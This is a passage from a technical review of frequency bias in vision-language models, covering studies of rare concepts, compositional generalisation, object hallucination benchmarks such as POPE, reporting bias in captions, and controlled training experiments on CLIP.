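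Comparing several collections helps less than it might, because mostly the same concepts are rare in all of them. The correlation between concept frequencies in different collections ranged from 0.63, for CC-3M and LAION-400M, to 0.97, for CC-12M and a collection of Flickr photographs, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Researchers studying a model with private training data can therefore use counts from an open collection as a reasonable substitute. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, has low accuracy on many of the classes that Parashar and colleagues found to be rare in LAION. But if a rare concept is difficult for some other reason, its low accuracy will seem to result from low frequency whichever collection is used. A better comparison would check whether accuracy changes with frequency for the concepts whose frequency differs most between collections. Experiments that set the training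 distribution provide stronger evidence still.

Bad labels can also distort the relation. Parashar and colleagues found a strong link between frequency and accuracy in most of their test sets, but not in a set of textures. That set has separate classes for "dotted" and "polka-dotted" and for "smeared" and "stained", so a reasonable answer can count as wrong.

Image quality also affects accuracy, especially for wildlife. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested a specialist model and four small general-purpose models from the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families on 96 species. Accuracy was 9.6 to 26.6 points lower on camera-trap pictures than on clear photographs. The drop was similar whether the models had to name the species or a broader group, which suggests that the cause was illegible images more than difficulty with fine distinctions. If the test images of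 rare animals come mostly from camera traps, this drop will look like frequency bias when accuracy is compared with training frequency.

Poor conditions and rarity can also compound each other. Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, trained an image classifier on 3.7 million camera-trap pictures, more than half from a single class. The classifier reached 99.40% accuracy on the standard test, but its predictions for rare species became unreliable when the test images differed sharply from the training images.

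Averaging within frequency groups hides how much accuracy varies between concepts in the same group. Five groups with average accuracies of 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70% lie on a straight line even if accuracy on individual concepts in every group ranges from 10% to 100%. A high correlation between group averages shows that frequency matters on the whole, but it isn't enough to predict accuracy on a single concept, such as bollards, from the number of bollards in the training data.

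### Rare combinations of common things

A photograph can show common objects in an unusual combination. If models needed training examples of every combination, no feasible dataset would be large enough.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that CLIP mostly works on combinations of objects that are missing from its training data. They took two standard retrieval test sets and kept the items whose objects all occurred in a model's training data but never all together. When searching for images from captions, CLIP models placed the right image in the top ten about as often for these new combinations as for familiar ones. When searching for captions from images, they did slightly worse on the new combinations.

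The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies did predict success. Two objects with 1,000,000 and 100 image-text pairs have a geometric mean of 10,000, the same as two objects with 10,000 each. A single rare object therefore greatly lowers the predicted success, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are the bottleneck.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a less comfortable result. They scored pairs of words by pointwise mutual information,

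$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)},$$

which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance. If one word appears in 1% of captions and another in 0.1%, chance alone would put them together in 0.001%. A pair that shares 0.01% of captions is ten times as common as that and has a positive score. Dividing by the separate frequencies means that two rare words don't get a low score merely for being rare.

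Qu and Xie then generated images of 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet object with something else, and tested how accurately a CLIP model classified the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the least associated pairs than for the 5% with the most associated pairs. Because an image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would exaggerate the effect, they also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. This left the main object unchanged except where the pasted picture covered it, and the difference was still 10 points.

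The two results are compatible because the tests have different requirements. In retrieval, recognising one distinctive object may be enough to get the right image into the top ten. Classification requires the right name to rank first despite interference from a second object. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if its objects had never all appeared together, so a caption with five objects could qualify even if every pair among them was common. CLIP can therefore handle new combinations, but it recognises the objects in them somewhat less accurately.

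Using a larger model barely reduced that loss. The gap on Qu and Xie's generated images was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest. Fine-tuning on pasted images cut the gap on other pasted images from 10 points to 1 but made little difference on the generated ones. The loss also appears in generative models. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a LAION-trained CLIP encoder, and its accuracy on open-ended questions about images was 15 points lower for the least associated concepts than for the most associated.

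Ordinary image classifiers can also be less accurate on images whose attributes, such as colour and texture, are rare overall. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, labelled images by 20 kinds of attribute and ranked how rare each value was within its class. A single rare attribute did not consistently lower accuracy, perhaps because an object with a rare colour can have a common shape. The pattern was clearer when they added up all 20 ranks for each image. One ImageNet classifier was 68.2% accurate on the 30% of test images with the most common attributes and 21.7% accurate on the 40% with the rarest. However, the total doesn't measure how rare a particular combination of attributes is, and an image with many rare attributes may be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity.

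### Let It Wag! and newer models

Udandarao and colleagues built a set called Let It Wag! to test models on rare concepts. It contains 130,000 images, spread evenly over 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M. Half of these concepts had fewer than 100 matched image-text pairs. The researchers checked the images by hand and limited overlap with training data by using only images from after January 2023.

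All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet. They describe the drop as up to 20 points, but in their full results it ranges from 11.5 to 36.8. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5% on ImageNet and 45.3% on the new test set. The two test sets have different images and different numbers of classes, so these differences don't strictly measure the gap between common and rare categories.

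Among the higher-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.58 extra points on Let It Wag!, so the gap between the two scores was smaller for better models. Model size was part of the reason. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap fell from 24.8 points for the smallest to 16.6 for one with about 17 times as many parameters. Training data mattered at least as much. For one fixed model design, the gap was 30.2 points with OpenAI's data and 16.2 with DataComp, a more recent collection. ImageNet scores above 80% also have less room to rise, which would narrow the gap even without special progress on rare concepts.

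These percentages come from models from 2021 to 2023 and are a poor guide to absolute accuracy today. Let It Wag! is still in use, for example in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026). For most newer models, only the developer can count concepts in the training data, so recent studies have relied on substitutes for frequency.

One substitute for training frequency is how often people look something up. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) grouped questions about people, places and other named things in pictures by monthly Wikipedia page views. Its system answered 74.3% correctly for subjects with more than 10,000 views. Accuracy fell to 65.8%, 54.2% and 41.2% in successively less viewed groups, the last with fewer than 100 views. That is about 11 points per tenfold change, similar in shape to the older log-linear relation. But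 the system also searches Wikipedia for its answers, so low popularity means less text to retrieve as well as less training data. In 26% of the failures the researchers examined, the subject was missing from the source text altogether.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compared accuracy with how often each emotion's name appears in books. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL did worse on emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness. That fits frequency bias, but contempt may also be harder to see in a face than happiness, and word counts in books are a poor substitute for counts of labelled pictures. *FishNet++* (2025) tests rare categories on a larger scale, covering 5,584 fish species with at least three images and 11,809 with only one or two. It reports poor recognition by general multimodal models. Its "rare" species are rare in the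 benchmark's own image collection, but they may not be rare in the models' training data.

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of older and newer contrastive models. It tests 37 models on 560 unusual concepts, including recent inventions, fictional things, and objects whose printed text conflicts with their appearance. A model counted as recognising a concept if its image-text similarity exceeded a threshold set on unrelated pictures. On roughly the harder half of the images, average recognition was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025. The 2021 figure may be unfairly low, because the researchers used a CLIP model from that year to select the hard images.

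They did not count training examples, and an unusual image can show a common object from a strange angle, so the results don't test the log-linear relation. The results do show that newer models are not steadily better on unusual images. Between 2024 and 2025, average recognition on the harder images rose by one point, but recognition fell in five of the seven groups of concepts.

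## Studies of what generated descriptions mention and leave out

A model that writes descriptions, unlike one that ranks fixed candidates, can leave out something visible (an omission) or mention something that isn't there (an invention, which most researchers call a hallucination). Frequency bias should cause both errors, because a biased model would leave out rare things and mention common things that aren't in the image.

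### Caption degeneration

*ControlCap* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for steering captions with chosen words, defines caption degeneration as a model's tendency to predict the most frequent captions and miss rarer ones. *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a captioning model generated "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court" for sixteen different photographs, although they differed in what the man was doing and whether anyone was watching.

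In *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018) compared the vocabulary of nine image captioning systems with that of people on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with five human captions each. Counting one caption per image, people used about 9,200 different words, while each system used between 598 and 2,611.

Some of the missing words never occurred in the training captions, so the researchers also measured coverage of only the words a captioner could have learned. The nine systems used 5% to 20% of these, even though a single use anywhere in the test set counted. Most captioners used about 60% of the most frequent tenth of these words but far fewer of the next tenth. Two systems had been trained against a second network that classified captions as human or machine-generated. They used nearly 90% of the most frequent tenth,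 but did no better than the others on the rarest 40%.

Six of the nine captioners copied between 40% and 61% of their captions word for word from the training data, while about 5% of human captions happened to match a training caption. None of the nine generated the words "elderly" or "toast", although each occurred more than 230 times in the training captions and describes something visible. Vocabulary counts can't show whether these omissions were recognition errors or selection errors.

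Wang and colleagues tested whether a captioner would assign a common caption a higher likelihood than a correct one even when the common caption was wrong. They took the five most frequent training captions and paired them only with images that lacked at least one object named in the caption. For 73% of images, the captioner gave at least one wrong caption a higher likelihood than at least one of the correct human captions. This criterion is easy to meet, because a wrong caption only needs a higher likelihood than the lowest-scoring human caption, which might have scored low simply because its wording was unusual.

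Standard metrics did little to discourage generic captions. One of them, SPICE, compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human annotations. Wang and colleagues built a program that detected only ten very common things, such as people, trees and sky, and listed those it found in a fixed sentence. The program scored 0.11 on SPICE, while a captioner trained to write distinctive captions scored 0.10.

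Later studies provide similar but less precise evidence. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that captioners trained with reinforcement learning used mostly frequent words, and *CaptionSmiths* (2025) still found limited vocabulary in the captioners it used for comparison. *VEGAS* (2026) turned captions of 332 video clips into vectors, placing captions with similar meanings close together. Two people's captions of the same clip were 1.53 apart on average, but a caption by Google's Gemini was only 1.07 from a human one. Gemini's captions were near the middle of the human captions and covered little of their variation. A model that picks the most probable description would produce this pattern, but the distances don't measure whether Gemini left out rare objects.

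### Inventing common objects

In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) counted the objects that four models invented in captions of COCO images. COCO has labels for 80 object classes. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the invented objects in an average image belonged to the ten most frequent classes. An even spread over the classes would give 12.5%.

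Counting the absent objects that a model mentions in its captions is awkward because the result depends on the prompt. The original LLaVA mentioned an absent object in 33% of its captions when the prompt asked for a short caption, and in 63% when it asked for a brief description. Li and colleagues therefore designed a test called POPE, in which the model answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The test has six questions for each of 500 images, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones.

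POPE has three settings, which differ in how they choose the absent objects. The random setting draws them at random. The popular setting takes the objects missing from the image that are most frequent in the dataset. The adversarial setting takes the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the image, so a picture of a dining table without chairs might be paired with a question about a chair. The results table gives accuracy in each setting, and guessing would score 50%. The last two rows come from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

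| Model | Measured by | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Li and colleagues | 77.8% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| InstructBLIP | Li and colleagues | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ren and colleagues | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen-VL | Ren and colleagues | 84.7% | 84.1% | 82.3% |

Nearly all of the decline for InstructBLIP comes from questions about absent objects. Its scores imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for 16% of the absent objects in the random setting, 31% in the popular setting and 45% in the adversarial setting. The increase from random to popular is the best measure of frequency bias here. The adversarial setting adds the effect of context but doesn't isolate it, because objects that often appear with others also tend to be common.

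The size of the gap depends on the test set-up. Ren and colleagues also tested InstructBLIP, using sampling instead of greedy decoding, and found a gap of 4.9 points between the random and adversarial settings, compared with 14.4 in the original study. Some models were too biased towards one answer for the settings to matter. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every setting.

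Models' yes-or-no answers about objects seem to reflect what they write in captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects in POPE, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and its captions mentioned 5 of them.

Wrong labels are a more serious problem. If COCO's annotators overlooked a small chair in the background, a model that detects the chair is marked wrong. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images and found that errors were unevenly distributed across the settings and that correcting them changed the ranking of models. Of the original 3,000 questions in each setting, it dropped 226 in the random setting, 273 in the popular one and 316 in the adversarial one, so doubtful questions are most common in the adversarial setting, where models score worst.

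For recent systems, label errors can account for most of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), a method for deciding when a model can answer after a single look at an image, produced 234 single-look answers that were wrong under POPE's original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 concerned ambiguous questions, which left 56 real errors. POPE also covers only 80 everyday classes, so it can test whether a model reports absent chairs more often than absent toasters, but not whether it overlooks bollards.

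### Masked objects in training images

A model could report an absent object because the picture contains something similar. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, limited this possibility by hiding the object. Their benchmark, POPEv2, uses 500 images from COCO's training set, which many vision-language models learn from. In a copy of each image, a black rectangle covers one object, and people checked that the object was no longer visible. The model must answer whether the object is present in each version.

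The smaller LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered "yes" for 95% of the originals but "no" for only 49% of the masked copies. Most of the newer open models were correct on 64% to 66% of the masked copies. In the Qwen2-VL family, the model with 72 billion parameters did worse on these copies than the one with 2 billion, with 64% accuracy compared with 94%.

Memory of the training images may be part of the problem. LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 score when the same test used COCO images it had not trained on. Context alone doesn't explain the difference, because a model could reasonably guess that a black rectangle beside a keyboard hides a monitor in both familiar and unfamiliar images. However, this comparison covered only one model.

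To locate the fault, Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect dogs from LLaVA-1.5's internal states and tested them on 177 images with the dog masked. The classifiers were right at least about 95% of the time, depending on the layer, while LLaVA's own answers were right 81% of the time. The researchers concluded that the bias lies mainly in the output layer, which would make the invented objects selection errors. But the correct answer was "no" for every test image, so a classifier that tended to miss dogs would have scored well. Dogs are also among the most familiar objects in the data.

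Their remedy, Obliviate, changes only the output layer, which holds about 2% of the model's parameters. The model first writes captions for its own training images. The researchers extract each phrase $\delta_j$ that contains an invented object, along with lead-in words such as "the room also contains", and then minimise

$$L=L_{\text{correct}}+\alpha\sum_j \log p(\delta_j\mid \text{image, prompt, preceding text}).$$

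The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on correct answers, which preserves the model's ability to write. The second lowers the probability of the invented phrases, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect. At $\alpha=0.05$, the highest of three settings, LLaVA-1.5 invented more objects than at the other two and sometimes repeated itself.

Obliviate raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on masked copies from 49% to 84%. The model's accuracy on the original images, calculated from the published scores, fell from 95% to 82%, so much of the gain could come from answering "no" more often. The share of its captions containing something invented also fell, from 46.7% to 34.7%. For Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters, that share fell only from 15.7% to 15.3%.

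These caption scores don't count objects that the model newly leaves out. Li and colleagues also don't report results by object frequency, so it is unknown whether Obliviate narrows the gap between common and rare objects. If it makes a model less likely to mention objects in general, mentions of rare objects could fall most, since their probabilities are already low.

### Testing the image encoder on its own

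Ren and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-1.5's errors come from its image encoder or its language model. They took the questions that the model got wrong in POPE's random setting and gave them to its CLIP encoder alone, matching each image against "A photo of a" followed by the object's name. The encoder was right in 83% of these cases. Since it could usually detect whether the object was there, the researchers concluded that hallucinations come mainly from the language model's tendencies.

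Their scores support a weaker conclusion, because they count any wrong answer as a hallucination and most of the wrong answers were omissions. In this setting, LLaVA-1.5 missed 27% of the objects that were present but wrongly reported only about 6% of those that were absent. The object was therefore present in about 82% of the failed cases, and the encoder was barely more accurate on them than a rule that always answers "present".

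The encoder's precision and recall show that it behaved much like such a rule. It answered "present" for 98% of the objects that LLaVA had missed, but also for about 85% of the objects that LLaVA had invented. The omissions may well be selection errors, but the 98% figure is weak evidence of this without the encoder's false-alarm rate on other absent objects. Ko and colleagues' finding that unmentioned objects usually scored higher than absent ones inside LLaVA-1.5 is better evidence. For invented objects, the encoder and the whole model mostly made the same mistake, which looks more like a recognition error.

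Ren and colleagues also compared the model's answer probabilities with the image, $p_m$, and without it, $p_u$. They measured the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p_m\|p_u)=\sum_y p_m(y)\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)},$$

which is zero when the image changes nothing. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it didn't. The image thus had less influence on the wrong answers, as one would expect if language habits had overridden it. But a recognition error would leave the same trace, because an image that provides little evidence also leaves the probabilities close to the prior.

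### What people leave out of captions

Generated descriptions omit some information because the people who wrote the training captions left it out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*. People say what seems worth saying, so someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the spectators. Kamath and colleagues predicted that captions would rarely say where objects are, how many there are, what is absent, or what happened before or will happen after.

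Researchers searched several training collections for words such as "left of", "three", "not" and "before", then checked samples by hand to see how often the words described something in the image. In LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion captioned web images, an estimated 0.1% of captions gave a position, 1.7% a count, 0.1% a negation and 0.2% a relation in time. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The instruction data for LLaVA-1.5, much of which GPT-4 wrote, had more of all four, but negation and time still appeared in only 1.4% and 0.6% of the examples.

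Models did badly on multiple-choice tests of the scarcest kinds. CLIP models trained on LAION scored 26% to 31% on position, where guessing would give 25%, and 52% to 59% on time, where guessing would give 50%. On negation they scored 12% to 13%, below the 25% from guessing, because they effectively ignored the word "not" and matched the attribute that followed it. They did better on counting, scoring 43% to 64% where guessing would give 11%, although the counting images came from LAION itself.

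These failures differ from omissions in generated captions because the tests included the right answer among the options, so the model only had to select it. Reporting bias can lead to such recognition errors. If captions rarely distinguish left from right, contrastive training does little to make the model encode the difference.

More data of the same kind didn't help much either. Kamath and colleagues evaluated 32 CLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. Larger scale didn't improve accuracy on position or time and barely improved it on negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding translated captions from other languages lowered the scores on three of the four tests and raised the negation score only from 11.5% to 15.5%.

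Scarcity in captions can't be the whole explanation, though. In the training data for Molmo, an open generative model, negation was more common than position (3.2% against 2.2%), yet the better of two Molmo models scored 41% on negation and 88% on position. This may be partly because Molmo also trained on the coordinates of objects, which the word counts leave out. The weakness on position can evidently be fixed, since some commercial models from 2024 were already close to perfect, with Gemini 1.5 Flash at 98.5%. Their developers don't publish the training data, so the cause of the high scores is unclear.

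The instructions given to annotators had a large effect on what their captions mentioned. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO images using one of four sets of instructions, three adapted from existing datasets and one that asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

| Instructions | Position | Count | Negation | Time |
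|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8% | 23% | 2% | 2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17% | 38% | 3% | 0% |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21% | 43% | 12% | 1% |
| All four kinds requested | 14% | 39% | 52% | 44% |

The LLaVA and PixMo instructions asked for positions and counts, and people supplied more of those but hardly any information about time. When asked for longer captions, annotators wrote more of what they would have mentioned anyway. With COCO's instructions and a 50-word minimum, positions and counts became about twice as common, but negation and time didn't appear at all.

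The evidence that better captions produce better models is weaker. Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a full training set, so they fine-tuned the larger LLaVA-1.5 on 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting. It then scored 54.4% on the counting test, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of examples, of which 6.9% involved counting. The test has 507 questions, so the difference is about 19 answers. This difference is in the expected direction, but it is small enough that chance could explain a good part of it.

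### Habits learned from text alone

A generative model's language component has usually been trained on far more text than its vision component has captions, and it contributes associations learned from that text. Ren and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and asked how many dwarfs there were. The model output "seven", both with the picture and without it. That answer almost certainly comes from the story, regardless of how many dwarfs appear in the model's training images.

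Patterns in text could also explain many of the findings on invented objects. Li and colleagues examined a caption of a scene with a remote control, a bed and a person, and found that LLaVA gave higher scores to "TV" and "laptop" than to other absent objects. Televisions and remote controls appear together in text as well as in photographs. POPE's adversarial setting ranks objects by how often they appear together in COCO images, and a ranking based on ordinary text would probably look similar. A model could therefore fail in that setting even if its visual training data were perfectly balanced.

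Removing the text-only preference reduces errors. Ren and colleagues' NoLan method increases the weight of the scores a model gives with the image, then subtracts the scores it gives without the image. With this method, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO images rose from 83.3% to 87.1% in POPE's random setting and from 79.0% to 83.8% in the adversarial one. The comparison probably overstates the harm done by the text-only preference, because the baseline sampled its answers and the subtraction also made the output less random, which can by itself improve accuracy on short answers.

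But text alone can't explain all of these findings. The captioners that van Miltenburg and colleagues studied had narrow vocabularies even though they learned to write mainly from image captions. LLaVA-1.5's lower score on masked images from its own training set must also have another cause, because its language habits were the same for familiar and unfamiliar images. To measure how much frequency in the visual data contributes, researchers have to change that frequency while keeping the language model the same.

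## Controlled experiments on frequency as a cause

Frequency may not be the only reason models handle colours better than relations in time. Web captions mention colours far more often, but Kamath and colleagues point out that colours are also easier to learn. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam".

To separate frequency from difficulty, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same amount of data and change only how often each category appears. Ideally, bollards would be rare and traffic lights common in one run, and the reverse in the other. If the model were more accurate on the more common category both times, difficulty could not explain the difference.

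A controlled experiment on frequency would also have to keep the wording of the captions the same. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), a CLIP model trained on COCO images did better with complete, consistent synthetic captions than with human ones.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) draws no causal conclusions, citing the expense of retraining a large model on altered data. Researchers who run retraining experiments use smaller datasets or artificial data.

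### Why CLIP depends less on frequency than a classifier does

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, compared open CLIP models with supervised classifiers, which learn from class labels instead of captions. A class's frequency in the training data predicted its accuracy less well for CLIP. To find out why, they ran about 400 smaller training experiments.

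Their main dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has about 450,000 photographs, each with an ImageNet label and text from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the researchers could train CLIP on the text and a classifier on the labels, using the same images and image encoder design. They measured the rank correlation between a class's frequency and its accuracy, and between its frequency and how often the model predicted it. A value of 1 means the two orderings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation can be high even when the head-tail gap is small. If accuracy rose steadily from 70% on the rarest class to 71% on the most common, the correlation would be 1 but the gap only one point.

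Richer captions raised CLIP's accuracy and weakened its link with frequency. The plainest captions were templates such as "a photo of a" plus the class name, and the richest combined a photograph's title, description and tags. Even with templates, which add almost nothing to a label, CLIP's predictions depended less on frequency than the classifier's did.

Much of the remaining difference came from the wrong answers that each loss compares with the right one. The classifier chooses among all 1,000 classes at every step, while CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch, and a batch of 1,024 covers only about 600 classes. Wen and colleagues gave the classifier a shorter list at each step, containing the classes in the batch plus, if needed, others drawn according to frequency. Its predictions then depended on frequency about as little as those of template-trained CLIP. The shortest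 lists reduced the bias most, but lists of about 100 classes worked best overall because they also improved accuracy.

Wen and colleagues suggest that a short list leaves out most of the dominant classes when the right answer is a rare one, so the model can learn the rare class without competing against them. A short calculation makes this more exact. Suppose class $k$ is on the list whenever it is the right answer, and on a share $r_k$ of lists when it isn't. If classes join the list independently, a perfectly trained classifier gives class $k$ the score

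$$f_k(x)=\log p(k\mid x)-\log r_k+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every class. With a complete list, $r_k=1$ for all classes, and the score keeps the full training prior. With short lists filled by frequency, $r_k$ is roughly proportional to the class's frequency, so subtracting its logarithm cancels the prior. In the earlier example of the blurred bollard, "traffic light" would appear as a wrong option nine times as often as "bollard", and the bollard's probability would rise from 0.31 to 0.80. Short lists thus act like logit adjustment. So does contrastive training, because common captions turn up more often as wrong answers in a batch.

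The comparison between CLIP and the classifier is imperfect because CLIP was trained with AdamW and the classifier with stochastic gradient descent, which learns rare classes more slowly. Wen and colleagues mention the optimizer as a possible further cause, but it can't explain the benefit of short lists, because the classifier used the same optimizer with both long and short ones.

### Changing the training data

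The same researchers also drew several sets of 450,000 images from LAION-400M. One matched the class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions, and the others kept the web's much greater imbalance. CLIP's results depended more on class frequency when the data were more imbalanced. This is good evidence that frequency itself affects the results, since the model, the source and the number of images stayed the same.

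As random samples grew from about 100,000 images to 3.26 million, accuracy rose and depended less on class frequency, even though class proportions hardly changed. CLIP also benefited from pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which the classifier couldn't use because they had no labels.

CLIP's advantage disappeared when examples became extremely scarce. Wen and colleagues cut some classes in ImageNet-Captions to one image or none. CLIP failed on these classes when trained from scratch, but did much better with a frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. A classifier needed both that encoder's class vectors and short lists of classes to do similarly well. OpenAI's model had already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, so its encoder probably supplied knowledge of classes that were rare only in the new data.

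The researchers then applied the idea to DINO, which learns from images without captions or labels by matching them to learned vectors called prototypes. The table gives the average score of a simple classifier trained on DINO's features across 12 other image datasets.

| Training images | Prototypes in total | Prototypes compared per step | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65,536 | 65,536 | 60.8 |
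| LAION subset | 65,536 | 65,536 | 56.7 |
| LAION subset | 16,384 | 16,384 | 57.1 |
| LAION subset | 65,536 | 16,384 | 60.0 |

Comparing fewer prototypes per step recovered 3.3 of the 4.1 points lost by training on web images. Reducing the total number of prototypes recovered only 0.4. These averages show that the features improved, but not whether rare categories gained more than common ones.

Large CLIP models still do worse on rare classes on average, but their accuracy varies widely from one rare class to another. Wen and colleagues list 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than ten matching captions in a collection of 15 million. CLIP's accuracy on them averaged 48% and ranged from 0% to 100%. "Potter's wheel" and "curly-coated retriever" each had one matching caption, yet CLIP recognised 72% of the potter's wheels and 6% of the retrievers. The caption search may have missed some examples,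 but a potter's wheel is also much harder to mistake for something else than a curly-coated retriever is. Some classes may be impossible to separate with any amount of data, such as ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### Common words that models neglect

Word frequency does not explain why contrastive models favour objects over attributes such as colour and size. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, measured this preference in 98 models with the score

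$$\text{object bias}=\tfrac12\left(\Delta_{\text{object}}-\Delta_{\text{attribute}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{object}}$ is the average similarity between images that share an object, minus the average similarity between images that don't. $\Delta_{\text{attribute}}$ is the same difference for attributes. Most models had a positive score, so objects influenced their image vectors more than attributes did. But in LAION-2B's captions, attribute words are more common than object words.

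Schrodi and colleagues proposed that the important quantity is how often captions mention something when it is in the picture. The caption of a photograph of a brown dog will usually include "dog" but only sometimes "brown". "Brown" can still be the more common word overall, because many other things are brown.

To test this, they built a dataset of handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, stroke thickness, swelling and fractures. The digit is the object, and the other five properties are its attributes. Captions are strings such as "5-large-yellow", so the researchers could set exactly how often each word appeared. They trained small CLIP models under four conditions, with the digit included in every caption. The table uses swelling, which has two possible words, as an example attribute.

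| Condition | Captions with a given digit word | Captions with a given swelling word | Captions that mention swelling | Object bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.41 |
| B | 10% | 23% | 47% | 0.34 |
| C | 10% | 37% | 73% | 0.29 |
| D | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.14 |

In condition A, every word is equally common, yet the model strongly favours digits. In the other three, attribute words are more common than digit words, and the model still favours digits. These scores are for the smallest of three vector sizes, but the bias stayed positive at all three. Word frequency therefore can't be the main cause. The bias falls from A to D, but this doesn't separate the two explanations, because attribute words become more frequent overall and captions also mention attributes more reliably.

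Digits might also be easier to learn than attributes. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training five more models. Each model's captions always mentioned one property, which differed between models, plus another chosen at random. Each model favoured the property that its captions always mentioned. This is close to the ideal swap, because the same property can be favoured or not depending on the captions.

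Their explanation is information imbalance, meaning that an image contains much more information than its caption. The image encoder has to produce a vector without access to the caption, so it matches captions best by emphasising what they usually mention. The text encoder has less of a problem because what a caption mentions is normally in the image. Image encoders did have the stronger object bias. Adding more attributes to the captions without changing the images reduced the bias and raised accuracy.

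Some bias remained even when captions mentioned everything, possibly because a digit distinguishes captions better than most attributes do. Naming the digit rules out about nine in ten of the other captions in a batch, while naming the swelling rules out only half.

The evidence from real photographs is less direct. Schrodi and colleagues trained CLIP on CC-12M with whole, half or quarter captions. Shorter captions pushed the image and text vectors further apart, as information imbalance predicts, but they did not measure object bias in this experiment. It is also unclear whether a lower bias score is useful in itself, since among the 98 models, those with less object bias were not clearly better at recognising attributes. Models that recognised objects well usually recognised attributes well too.

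A model can also learn attributes without attaching them to the right objects. *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why* (Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox, 2025) reports that CLIP models fail to distinguish "a yellow submarine and a blue bus" from the same phrase with the colours swapped.

### Rare abnormalities in rendered scenes

Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, found a cause of failure that has little to do with rarity. They built CLEVR-Radiology, a set of 60,000 rendered scenes with two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder in nearly fixed positions. Each object has a colour, a size and a material, and the resulting 12 attributes stand in for medical findings. Six attributes are each abnormal in 20% of scenes, and the other six in 3%. For example, an abnormal sphere size represents an enlarged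 heart (20%), and an abnormal cylinder size represents a fracture (3%). Each scene has a template-generated report that mentions every abnormality but only some of the normal attributes.

Gao and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of text per image (a full report, its summary or one sentence) and which texts counted as correct in the loss. They kept the 20% and 3% rates fixed, so the experiment does not test what happens when a finding becomes rarer. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that an image with an abnormality scores higher for that abnormality than an image without it, which is 50% for random guessing.

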